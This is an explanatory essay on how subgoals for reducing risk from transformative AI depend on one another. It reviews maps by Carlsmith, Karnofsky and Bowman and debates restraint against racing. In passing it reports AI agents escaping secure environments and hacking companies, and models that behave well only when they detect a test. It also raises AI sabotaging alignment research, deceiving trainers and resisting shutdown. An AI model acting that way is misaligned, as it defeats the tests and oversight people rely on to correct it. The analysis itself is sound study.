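# How the subgoals for reducing risk from transformative AI depend on one another

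## What are the subgoals, and in what ways can one depend on another?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. People who try to reduce its risks usually work on narrower aims, or subgoals. Some look for training methods that make a system do what its builders intend. Others test how dangerous a finished system is, try to get rival companies to accept common rules, or help hospitals and power grid operators prepare for attacks. The outcome of one subgoal often changes what the others can achieve. For example, a test that exposes a dangerous system does little good if nobody has the power to stop its release.

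The term "transformative AI" is loosely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions from 2016 to 2019 and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, including the two that use past economic revolutions as a benchmark. This ambiguity matters a good deal for forecasting when such AI will arrive, but less for the links between subgoals, since a safety test needs someone able to act on its results whether or not the system being tested would transform the economy.

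### The risks at issue

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. The full definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for planning emergency responses. The 2026 safety report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Later events have made that conclusion somewhat less reassuring. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that by August 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Such an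 escape does not meet the definition as long as the developer can still shut the agents down, but it is a step toward loss of control.

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

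The third risk is concentration of power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, or systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, to seize a state. Economic growth could also concentrate power. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if AI makes the growth rate itself rise with the size of the economy, the leader's proportional advantage widens over time even though both countries follow the same curve, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that making AI obedient does not remove the risk, which can arise while the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. It also cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone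 who predicts one has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

### Four groups of subgoals

A subgoal is narrower than "reduce AI risk" and broader than one project or law. Some authors prefer the term "intermediate goal", as in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The think tank wrote to 229 people for the survey in late 2022 and received 107 responses. In the survey's comparison from global health, "develop cheaper malaria vaccines" is an intermediate goal, while "improve health" is too broad and a single vaccine trial is too narrow. The survey listed 53 candidate goals for AI, which make 1,378 pairs. That is one reason why people who have mapped the field sort the goals into groups first, and four groups are enough here.

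The first subgoal is to have technical methods that developers can apply to build safe AI, either by using training to shape a system's motives or by limiting what it could do if its motives turned out bad.

Safety research and evaluation make up the second group. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and on limiting harm if they do not. Automated alignment research is safety research that AI systems largely carry out. Risk evaluation measures and forecasts how dangerous a system or a development step is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, recommends tracking precursors of loss of control such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. Evaluators can assemble their findings into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build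 or use. The distinction between this group and the first is not sharp, but it is useful because research can go on for years without producing a method that is practical for any developer to use.

The next subgoals are capability restraint and coordination. Capability restraint means slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. A company can do this alone, for example by using a lead over its competitors to do extra safety work. Coordination means that several companies or states follow common rules, whether set by agreement or by law. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement.

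The last group contains cross-cutting measures, such as building expertise or strengthening public institutions, which support many subgoals. It also includes societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a simple picture of how these groups fit together. It places every AI system on a single scale of power. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its "safety range" is the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier from passing the safety range. Safety research raises the safety range, restraint holds the frontier down, and risk evaluation estimates where the two lie. The cross-cutting measures correspond to what Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", the general health of a society's institutions, science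 and public debate, which affects all the rest, often indirectly.

Carlsmith acknowledges that using one scale is a drastic simplification. Real developers differ in both C and S, so one careful company does not make the others careful. But separating C from S clears up a common confusion. "Technical capability" can mean either the ability to make AI safe (S) or the power of AI itself (C), so a call for more of it could be a call for safety or for faster AI development. Below, "AI capability" means only what an AI system can do, and "the technical ability to make AI safe" means S.

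### Prerequisites, complements, substitutes and conflicts

A dependency is any relation in which the outcome of one subgoal changes the chance or the value of success on another. Development planners faced the same problem with the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. In a conversation with Trimmer (2016), in *Q&A*, Måns Nilsson of the Stockholm Environment Institute described a seven-point scale for the interactions between goals, from +3 ("indivisible") to −3 ("cancelling"). A single scale combines the strength of a link with its type. For AI, the type matters more because it determines which subgoals to pursue first and which can be left out.

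One subgoal is a prerequisite for another if the second cannot work at all without it. For example, Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* proposes making it illegal for a company to proceed with dangerous development until a neutral third party certifies that the company meets clear safety standards. Such a law cannot work until the third party has a trustworthy way to measure danger.

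Two subgoals are complements when progress on either one makes progress on the other more valuable. For example, an extra carpenter adds more to a workshop with plenty of tools than to one with few. Carlsmith's basic argument for restraint has the same form. Safety research takes time, so a slowdown is more valuable when researchers have promising work to do during it, and that work is more useful if they have time to finish it.

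Substitutes are the reverse case, because progress on either one makes the other less valuable. A town with a good bridge gains little from a ferry. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons and a public health system that can contain an outbreak are also substitutes, because the more attempts the safeguards block, the fewer outbreaks there are to contain.

Two subgoals conflict when progress on one sets the other back. In Nilsson's example, the spread of modern energy works against climate goals when the energy comes from fossil fuels, though less so as renewables replace them. Carlsmith worries about a similar conflict in AI, because many versions of international restraint would concentrate power over AI development among a few actors. Such restraint could reduce the risk of losing control of AI while increasing the risk of tyranny.

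Conflicts and substitutes are easy to confuse. The bridge and the ferry are substitutes because building the bridge makes the ferry less useful, but a town with both is still at least as well off as a town with one, leaving cost aside. Burning coal to light villages creates a conflict because it actually worsens the climate. A funder can pick the cheaper of two substitutes, but when goals conflict, the funder has to look for a different means to the same end, such as renewables for energy.

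The direction of a dependence also matters. Electricity in people's homes helps education, for example, but better education does not directly produce electricity. Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck (2016), in *Policy*, recommend checking the direction of the effect for any pair of goals, along with whether it is reversible and how large it is.

### A test for complements and substitutes

Economists have an exact test. Let V(a, b) be the value of having made progress a on one subgoal and b on the other. Ask what one more step on the first subgoal is worth when the second has hardly begun, and then ask again when the second is far advanced. If the answer goes up, the two are complements; if it goes down, they are substitutes. As a formula, the sign of the cross-derivative decides:

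$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial a\,\partial b} > 0 \;\text{ (complements)}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial a\,\partial b} < 0 \;\text{ (substitutes)}.$$

If neither of two subgoals ever depends on the other, funders lose nothing by pursuing each on its own merits. Where one does depend on the other, funders have a reason to consider a connected portfolio, choosing funding, order and timing for both together.

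Many subgoals, such as a treaty, are either achieved or not. For these cases, *Supermodularity*, Yildiz's lecture notes for an MIT game theory course, defines complements without derivatives. Two subgoals are complements if the value of achieving both plus the value of achieving neither exceeds the value of achieving only the first plus the value of achieving only the second. Yildiz also separates two things that people call complementarity. One activity can *enable* another, as a prerequisite does, or it can make the other *more profitable*, which is the sense in the formula above.

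Complementarity is symmetric for any smooth V because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. If restraint makes research more valuable, research makes restraint more valuable by the same amount. A prerequisite can hold in only one direction, as with the clinic, which needs the power line even though the line works without it.

The sign also depends on what V measures. If V = ab, the cross-derivative is 1. But log V = log a + log b, which has a cross-derivative of 0, so measuring V on a log scale removes the complementarity. V therefore has to be something that people want to maximise for its own sake, such as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and not an expert's rating on a scale of one to ten.

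### Needing all, or needing any

The two simplest structures show the difference when the measure is the probability of a good result. Let a and b now be the chances of success on two subgoals, and suppose that neither outcome affects the other. If a good result requires both successes, its probability is ab. If either is enough, its probability is a + b − ab, with a cross-derivative of −1. When b is 60%, raising a from 60% to 70% adds 6 percentage points to the probability of a good result in the first case and 4 in the second. When b is 90%, the same increase adds 9 points in the first case and only 1 in the second.

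The gap widens with three subgoals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 60% chance of success. If overall success requires all three, its probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If any one is enough, overall failure requires all three to fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the probability of success is 93.6%. The same three efforts leave the world in serious trouble in the first case and fairly safe in the second. Mixed structures fall in between. If success requires the first subgoal and at least one of the other two, its probability is 0.6 × 0.84, or about 50%.

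The 93.6% figure depends on the assumption that the three subgoals fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that a shared cause would make all three fail if it occurred, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. If each subgoal's overall chance of success stays at 60% and the shared cause has a 20% chance of occurring, each subgoal must succeed 75% of the time when the cause does not occur. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or 78.8%. The same method gives the other rows.

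| Chance that a shared cause ruins all three | Success if all three must succeed | Success if any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 33.8% | 78.8% |
| 30% | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the last row the three efforts all succeed or all fail, so having three is no better than having one. (The middle column rises because efforts that fail together also succeed together.) If a shared cause of failure has a 20% chance of occurring, no number of backups can raise the chance of success above 80%. A fourth subgoal of the same kind then adds less than one percentage point, compared with nearly four if the subgoals were independent. Halving the chance of the shared cause, with everything else held fixed, adds almost ten.

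In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai make the same point about technical safeguards. They imagine ten safeguards that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases; if they are perfectly correlated, once in ten. Dung and Mai then examine which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven real techniques. The techniques that are easy to adopt are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three rely on the same standard training process, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

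Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own account, exploratory. It contains no measured failure rates, and it compares techniques within one group of subgoals. But a shared cause of failure can also affect more than one group. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become better at telling a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, three safeguards that look separate can fail together: the researchers conclude that their training method worked, the evaluators pass the model, and the regulator who would have blocked its release sees no reason to.

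### The same pair can be both

Few real pairs of subgoals fit only one category. Dafoe (2020), in *AI governance*, considered the problems of making advanced AI safe and managing the competition between its developers. A developer who believes that the winner of a race will take everything has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Dafoe held that work on one problem can sometimes substitute for work on the other, because progress on either can lower the burden on the other. Work on the two can also be complementary. Technical advances in verification could make global coordination easier, and a better understanding of the dangers of competition could help safety researchers choose what to work on.

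Dafoe offered these as illustrations, without a model behind them. When each applies depends partly on what "work on competition" means. It can mean easing the race, which takes pressure off safety researchers, or it can involve a new verification tool that one field makes and the other uses.

But even a single well-defined pair can switch between being substitutes and being complements. Suppose researchers produce r units of safety knowledge a year, restraint gives them t years, and building a particular AI system safely requires N units. Suppose also that every unit up to N is equally valuable and any unit beyond N has no value. If N is 12, doubling the pace of research from 2 units a year to 4 adds 6 useful units over three years but none over six, because six years would have been enough at the old pace, so research and restraint are substitutes. If N is 100, the same doubling adds 6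 useful units over three years and 12 over six, so they are complements.

The relation between a slowdown and safety research depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which nobody knows. Carlsmith calls this difficulty the "problem profile" and treats it as a fact of nature that people can investigate but cannot choose. Two people who disagree about whether a slowdown could replace safety research may agree on all the economics and differ only in their guess at this difficulty.

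## Which maps of the subgoals and their dependencies have been drawn?

The most literal map so far is *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a proposal from September 2025 (TAI stands for transformative AI). It calls for an equivalent of the Sustainable Development Goals for AI, because each government now has to work out alone how a large body of expert recommendations fits together. It opens with the question of what governments should do differently if researchers succeed or fail at building robust tests for the most advanced models.

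An earlier literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorted the field into problems, options and proposals. This helps readers find material on a topic, but it does not order the goals. The 2025 work is sorted by purpose instead.

### Nine subgoals and the arrows between them

They collected about 50 overviews of recommended measures from AI companies, governments, academics and civil society, and listed every measure they found. They rewrote the measures at a similar level of detail, merging some and splitting others, and then grouped them in three rounds according to what each measure is for. Six experts in AI governance reviewed the groups. The result has three high-level goals: developing the means to create safe transformative AI, ensuring that the systems in use are safe, and making society resilient to disruption. Within these the drafters distinguish nine subgoals:

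1. Find technical methods for making AI safe.
2. Settle on best practices for developers to follow.
3. Let regulators see what developers are doing.
4. Give governments more control over AI.
5. Keep AI out of the hands of bad actors.
6. Give the leading developers incentives to make their systems safe.
7. Prepare society to absorb disruption.
8. Prepare society to withstand a catastrophe.
9. Take cross-cutting measures, which serve many of the other goals at once.

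Arrows in the accompanying diagram stand for dependencies, defined as cases where one element "generally has significant implications for the success of the other". The text describes one of these dependencies: developing the means to create safe AI (1) comes before establishing safety practices (2).

This definition is too broad to guide a decision. It covers prerequisites, complements, substitutes and even conflicts, since a goal that undermines another has implications for its success. If research produces no reliable way to make powerful systems safe, work on best practices has to wait if the arrow from 1 to 2 marks a prerequisite, but strict practices such as limited releases become more urgent if the two goals are substitutes. The drafters wanted to tell governments what to do after such a failure, but the diagram doesn't do this because both readings fit the same arrow.

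The example is only partly right. A standards body can't tell companies to use a training method that nobody has invented, but a company can test its models for dangerous abilities before release, or guard them against theft, without knowing how to give a model good motives.

The drafters note gaps in their coverage and suggest that the resilience goals are more abstract than the rest. As next steps, they propose consulting experts more widely and checking for completeness against a catalogue of measures from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The most important item on their list is research into the dependencies, redundancies and synergies between specific policy actions, with case studies of laws such as the EU AI Act. That research would produce the detailed dependency map the project needs. So far the drafters have only a simplified mock-up of a tool for displaying such a map.

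The nine subgoals don't include agreement between rival states, and the list of next steps doesn't mention this gap. One reader remarked that the subgoals are mostly things countries would do out of self-interest, with little need for international cooperation. The proposal's author replied that cooperation is one possible action for stopping bad actors. Because cooperation is treated as a possible action and not as a subgoal, a map of the dependencies between subgoals can't show what it depends on or what depends on it.

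### Carlsmith's model and its waystations

Carlsmith derived the subgoals from an account of what it would take to avoid losing control. In this account, a developer can keep its capability frontier inside its safety range in three ways: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Backdrop capacity contributes to all three.

Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where some of the rock has toxic slime on it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress), a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (restraint). They need all three, because a brighter flashlight does little if they can't stop walking, and stopping never gets them past the slime if they have no lamp to melt it.

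Whether all three are necessary depends on the outcome sought, though. Carlsmith accepts two outcomes. "Victory" means avoiding loss of control and gaining the main benefits of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. "Costly non-failure" means avoiding loss of control but giving up some of those benefits. Victory requires enough safety progress to bring superintelligence within the safety range, plus enough restraint and accurate enough evaluation to avoid unsafe steps in the meantime. Costly non-failure can come from restraint alone, if it is strong enough that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, so safety research may help but isn't necessary.

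The model also makes the overall chance of success depend on how hard the technical problem turns out to be. Let h stand for a possible level of difficulty. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(\text{success}\mid h).$$

People can change only the second factor, society's chance of coping at each level of difficulty. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being moderate and a 20% chance of being severe, and that society would cope with an easy problem 95% of the time, a moderate one 60% of the time and a severe one 10% of the time. The overall chance of success is then 67.5%. Better safety methods that raise the chance of coping with a moderate problem from 60% to 80% add 6 percentage points to the total. Stronger restraint that raises the chance of coping with a severe problem from 10% to 30% adds 4. If the probabilities of a moderate and a severe problem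 were swapped, restraint would add more than better methods. Carlsmith concludes that people should put effort where it adds most to the overall chance of success, and should not insist on plans that would work at every level of difficulty.

Developers differ in their frontiers and safety ranges, but published research, shared tests and common rules affect all of them at once, and one developer can help the others by contributing to these. The model has no closer equivalent to a subgoal of coordination, which Carlsmith treats as part of restraint.

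The model has another part, which is more like a route map. A waystation is a milestone short of the final aim that people can nevertheless plan toward. Carlsmith describes several routes between waystations, and they do not all run in the same direction:

- **From a pause to better human researchers.** As Carlsmith understands it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, favours a global pause as the first step. The second is enhanced human labour, for example through whole brain emulation, which means running a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer. The enhanced humans would then work out how to make AI safe. The pause has to come first because emulation might take a long time to develop.
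- **From moderately capable AI to safe superintelligence.** Developers would first build safe AI systems that can do alignment research, and these would help make more advanced systems safe.
- **From AI to brain emulation.** A narrow scientific AI could speed up work on emulation, which would bring the AI route and the MIRI route together.
- **From AI to a pause.** AI systems could help states evaluate risks, negotiate and monitor compliance. Carlsmith doubts that this would help much if states could already pause and simply lack the political will.

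A pause therefore comes first on one route, while on another AI has to help bring it about. Carlsmith lists further waystations, including mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe, a coalition of safety-minded states, and a regime in which rivals sabotage one another's dangerous projects, but doesn't explain what would lead to most of them. Carlsmith asks only that it be clear why the path gets much easier after a good waystation, and recommends working toward many at once.

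It is also unclear which of these milestones are stopping points. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* calls a final state an "endgame" and argues that a strategy needs one and a plausible way to reach it. MIRI sees a pause as a way to gain time for other work, but for someone content with costly non-failure, a lasting pause could be the endgame, and the arrows leading out of it would not matter much.

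### Two older plans ordered by phase

Two earlier plans order the subgoals by how powerful AI systems have become. In June 2023 Holden Karnofsky published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which describes two phases. In the first, developers have to build AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans and also safe. In the second, the problem is to stop anyone in the world from deploying dangerous systems even though safe ones are possible. The safe systems from the first phase help with the second, and could turn a small lead for cautious developers into a large one.

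Karnofsky preferred the word "playbook" to "plan" because a plan suits a goal such as starting a company, where doing nothing certainly fails and several separate steps must all succeed. He thought that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little further effort, and that several moves could each improve the odds whether or not the others worked.

The playbook has four such moves: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. For each, Karnofsky asked what a small improvement would do, and whether a big success could put the world in a good position even if the other three went badly. A cheap alignment technique that also worked on vastly superhuman systems would be enough. Standards that began as voluntary promises and that governments eventually enforced internationally might also be enough. A careful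 company with a lead of several months could use that time for automated alignment research. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to the president of Anthropic, which might be such a company.) Karnofsky conceded that a big success in information security mostly would not be enough, except in a far-fetched case where the defences are good enough to contain misaligned AI.

The four moves are more connected than this framing suggests. A convincing demonstration that a model was deceiving its trainers would strengthen the case for standards, and standards would create a financial reward for anyone with a good approach to alignment. The careful company could pay for alignment research and develop practices for others to copy, but it would lose its lead if a rival stole its model. The moves look like complements if each succeeds only partly, which seems far more likely than one succeeding completely.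 If one did succeed completely, they would be substitutes, since little risk would be left for the others to remove.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, gave his personal view of what a company like Anthropic would have to achieve. Its three chapters correspond to the power of the company's best models. In the first, AI can't yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely. In the second it can, and the company has AI systems "do our homework", meaning much of the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman lists no tasks because the decisive work has by then either succeeded or failed.

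This is much closer to a plan in Karnofsky's sense, with explicit deadlines. Anthropic assigns its models safety levels, and higher levels require stronger protections. Bowman wanted good tests for level 4 to be ready by the time models reached level 3, and tests for level 5 by level 4, because AI advances quickly and a good test takes many attempts. Before the second chapter ends, the company must know how to align systems well beyond human ability, or at least how to rule out a catastrophic loss of control. Some links connect different groups of subgoals. For instance, better outside defences against cyberattacks can support a safety case because they block some of the ways a failure inside the company could cause harm outside it.

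Bowman trusted the division into chapters less than the tasks themselves, because the division assumes that danger rises fairly predictably with capability. For example, Bowman expected protection against all but the most sophisticated state attackers to be enough for early transformative AI, and reserved the strongest protection for the next level of capability. But an AI system that greatly speeds up AI research is already extremely valuable to a state, even if it is no better than a good human researcher. The strongest protection would then be needed earlier than the division implies.

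The handover to AI researchers is an even shakier step. In a personal essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in April 2025, Bowman wrote that if the models a developer relied on had motives to sabotage its work, the developer would either be unable to trust its best tools or, worse, trust them and miss the sabotage. Ideally, before relying on them, it would learn enough to be confident when its alignment process had worked. Bowman thought developers were unlikely to align their models well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they had. About eight months after publishing the checklist, Bowman therefore doubted that developers would meet one of its main prerequisites.

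### What surveys of experts add

The maps described so far come from individuals or small teams. Rethink Priorities sought the wider field's views in its late 2022 survey, which had a response rate of 47%. Respondents described their overall plan for managing transformative AI, reported how they would feel about funding for each of the 53 intermediate goals, suggested other goals, and estimated the risk of catastrophe and the arrival date of transformative AI.

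The survey's answers have been used less in public than they could have been. Rethink Priorities put its summary in a shared folder with a policy on passing on the contents, and its public announcement gives no figures for agreement or disagreement on any goal. The survey is also dated, as one of the researchers later commented that it came before ChatGPT and other events that greatly changed the work to be done, and that readers might notice some odd omissions.

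Even the survey's full results could show little about dependencies, because its questions covered the 53 goals one at a time. A respondent who favours funding both verification and a treaty may think the treaty is worthless without verification, or that either would be enough on its own. To distinguish these views, researchers would have to ask respondents how much they would value one goal if another succeeded, and how much if it failed.

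The survey grew out of a more basic difficulty. Open Philanthropy, which later commissioned it, was often unsure whether reaching an intermediate goal would be good or bad for society in the long run, let alone whether the goal could be reached. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this "sign uncertainty". In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that much had changed. His *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* lists goals that seemed likely to improve the odds of a good outcome, though only as personal opinions that might easily change.

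Public figures exist for narrower measures. GovAI's *New Survey*, from 2023, asked experts about 50 safety and governance practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. The most disputed practice, with 16.2% against, was "avoid capabilities jumps", a mild form of capability restraint. Respondents could endorse nearly every practice on the list without agreeing on where to start.

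### Where the maps agree, and what the arrows rest on

All four main maps put the technical ability to make AI safe before the safe use of very powerful systems. That is nearly true by definition, so the agreement means little. A more substantial agreement is that Carlsmith, Karnofsky and Bowman all treat automated alignment research as a promising step toward safe superintelligence, though MIRI's route bypasses it.

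Two proposals about public institutions also agree on building general capacity early. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* sets out twenty policy options in three interdependent pillars, and describes six cross-cutting actions as a prerequisite. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build up their capacity now while avoiding overregulation in the short term. In Carlsmith's model, by contrast, backdrop capacity supports everything else but doesn't have to come first.

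The maps differ on the direction of some arrows. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* draws an arrow from safety methods to safety practices. Karnofsky says practices can also influence methods, since even a loose voluntary standard could push companies to invest more in methods. Both can be right, in which case the two subgoals form a loop and work on one doesn't have to wait for the other.

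The maps also disagree about where resilience belongs. The 2025 proposal treats it as a separate high-level goal, while Carlsmith counts "hardening" the world against rogue AI as safety progress, because it limits what a badly behaved system could do. The difference matters because a developer can cite stronger power grids and hospitals as a reason to build a more powerful system if they widen the safety range. If resilience is a separate goal, they are a backup in case the developer makes a mistake.

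The grounds for the arrows are thinner than the diagrams make them look:

| Link | Source | Ground for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods come before safety practices | *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* | Grouping of about 50 sources, with review by six experts |
| Standards bring more investment in alignment | Karnofsky | Reasoning about companies' incentives |
| A pause comes before enhanced human labour | Carlsmith, on MIRI's strategy | Brain emulation might take a long time |
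| Tests come one safety level ahead of the models | *The Checklist* | Good tests take many attempts |
| Cross-cutting actions come before other options | CFG | Policy analysis built on five scenarios |

None of these grounds measures what happened to one subgoal when another succeeded or failed. CFG's method is the most systematic, but a scenario test can show that a policy performs well in five different futures without showing that it has to come first in any of them. The case studies that the 2025 drafters proposed would be better evidence. For example, a researcher could check whether regulators applying the EU AI Act had to postpone a rule because nobody had a reliable test to go with it.

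The maps are also not independent of one another. Carlsmith's notes cite both Karnofsky and Bowman. The 2025 proposal deliberately collects mainstream recommendations, Karnofsky claims no new ideas, and Bowman says most of the ideas in the checklist came from outside Anthropic. When several maps show the same dependency, the agreement may come from a single argument that has circulated among people who read each other's work.

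An arrow can also depend on the kind of future a person is aiming for. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine broad visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI, and assess which policy objectives are desirable under each. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under visions that involve preserving an international balance of power. Which vision seems best depends on open questions such as how fast AI will progress, so anyone who draws a single set of arrows has taken a position on those questions, perhaps without noticing.

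The sharpest disagreement is over AI capability. The nine subgoals of the 2025 proposal do not include it, and in Carlsmith's basic picture, restraint has to hold back the capability frontier. Bowman called staying close to that frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the first chapter, subject to safety constraints. He argued that a company's safety work depends largely on access to the most advanced models.

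## Does safety research need more capable AI first?

Bowman wanted Anthropic to stay near the frontier because safety work depends on access to the best models. The same reasoning, taken a little further, counts against slowing AI down at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. They describe it as supporting the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build artificial general intelligence before its rivals do.

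### Why slowing AI might slow safety as well

Part of the argument is that researchers will eventually need to align systems that match or exceed people in many fields, and it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker models will carry over. A lie detector that works on a model that lies clumsily may fail on one that lies well, and researchers can't test this until such a model exists.

Powerful AI systems can also do some of the safety research themselves, and more of it as they improve. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then use it to align stronger systems.

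If safety progress comes mostly from these two sources, the safety range rises only when the capability frontier does. Halving the speed of AI development then also halves the speed of safety research. Researchers understand each new level of AI no better when it arrives later, so the delay postpones the benefits of AI and adds almost no safety. On this view, safety research requires more capable AI and conflicts with restraint.

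But neither part of the argument shows that the next model has to come soon. Researchers can't study a model until it exists, but they can then keep studying it, and using it as an assistant, for as long as its developer holds off on building a successor.

### Less time at each level

In their reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that safety research needs capable AI, but still conclude that faster development is less safe. They suppose, for simplicity, that racing doubles the speed of AI development. A stronger generation of AI then replaces each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it. Researchers get less safety work out of each generation, and so have done less in total by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. If the danger grows with capability, racing therefore makes development less safe.

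As an example with invented numbers, suppose that AI passes through four levels before it reaches a fifth, which is dangerous, and that better AI assistance doubles the pace of safety research at each level.

| Level | Units of safety work per month | Total if each level lasts 12 months | Total if each level lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 24 |
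| 4 | 8 | 96 | 48 |
| All work before level 5 | | 180 | 90 |

The slower developer has done twice as much safety work by the time it reaches level 5. Comparing the two developers on the same date makes speed look good for safety, because it ignores the difference in their AI's capabilities. After two years, the faster developer has done 90 units of safety work and is about to build level 5, while the slower one has done only 36 and is about to build level 3.

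So the disagreement is partly about whether to measure the safety work done by a given date or by the time AI reaches a given capability level. The capability level matters if the danger comes from one's own systems. But if a careless rival will reach level 5 in two years whatever anyone else does, the date matters, because 90 units of published safety research are more useful than 36. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a rival's plans are so fixed, since when one country races, others become more likely to.

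In the table, an extra month adds eight units at level 4 and one at level 1. If AI assistance does improve this fast, a developer that can slow down for only a few months should do so late in the process.

The reply depends on researchers always having more useful work to do on the current generation of models, and they may not. Suppose each level offers only six units of useful safety work, after which researchers can learn nothing more without a stronger model. Both developers then reach level 5 with 24 units, and the slower one has done no more safety work despite taking two extra years. The original argument depends on something like this being true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason from a simplified model and offer no data on how soon researchers run out of useful work, so their reply shows that a slowdown can be useful even if safety research depends on capable AI, but it can't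 show how useful.

They add that fierce competition pulls both people and AI systems away from safety work, which would lower both the monthly figures in the table and the number of months. They also point out that alignment research by itself addresses only one of the five catastrophes they list, a takeover by misaligned AI. Another is a preventive war by a country that fears losing the race. Avoiding that takes political agreement. Language models can help people deliberate, but legislatures and diplomats do not start working twice as fast when AI companies do.

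A defender of speed has a better answer available, which is that AI may accelerate safety research too. Let AI multiply the pace of capability progress by $g_C$ and the pace of safety research by $g_S$. A level that used to last $T$ months now lasts $T/g_C$, and researchers who used to do $r$ units a month now do $g_S r$. The safety work done at that level is

$$rT \times \frac{g_S}{g_C}.$$

If AI capabilities advance twice as fast, safety research also has to move twice as fast to get the same amount of work done at each level of capability. If safety research speeds up by more than that, we would be better prepared at every level than if capabilities had advanced at the slower pace.

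### What automated alignment research needs beforehand

Any large increase in $g_S$ would have to come from automated alignment research, which has its own prerequisites. The developer has to be able to rule out deliberate sabotage by the AI, or at least catch it. People need a way to check the AI's work. The company also has to give this research computing power that all its other teams want.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the last of these matters. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team behind its 2023 plan. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it never kept the promise.

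Developers want AI systems to do alignment research because people have not yet worked out how to make powerful AI trustworthy, but safely handing the research to AI seems to require a powerful AI that is already trustworthy. Bowman's doubts about sabotage, described earlier, stem from the same problem.

Checking an AI's work can partly replace trusting the AI. If a benchmark determines whether a fix works, a hostile AI gains little by submitting a bad one. For this reason, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) calls such tasks comparatively safe to automate. It also cites a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous where people have to judge its work, because their judgment is flawed and they may miss its errors. Tasks that depend more on human judgment therefore require more trust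 in the AI.

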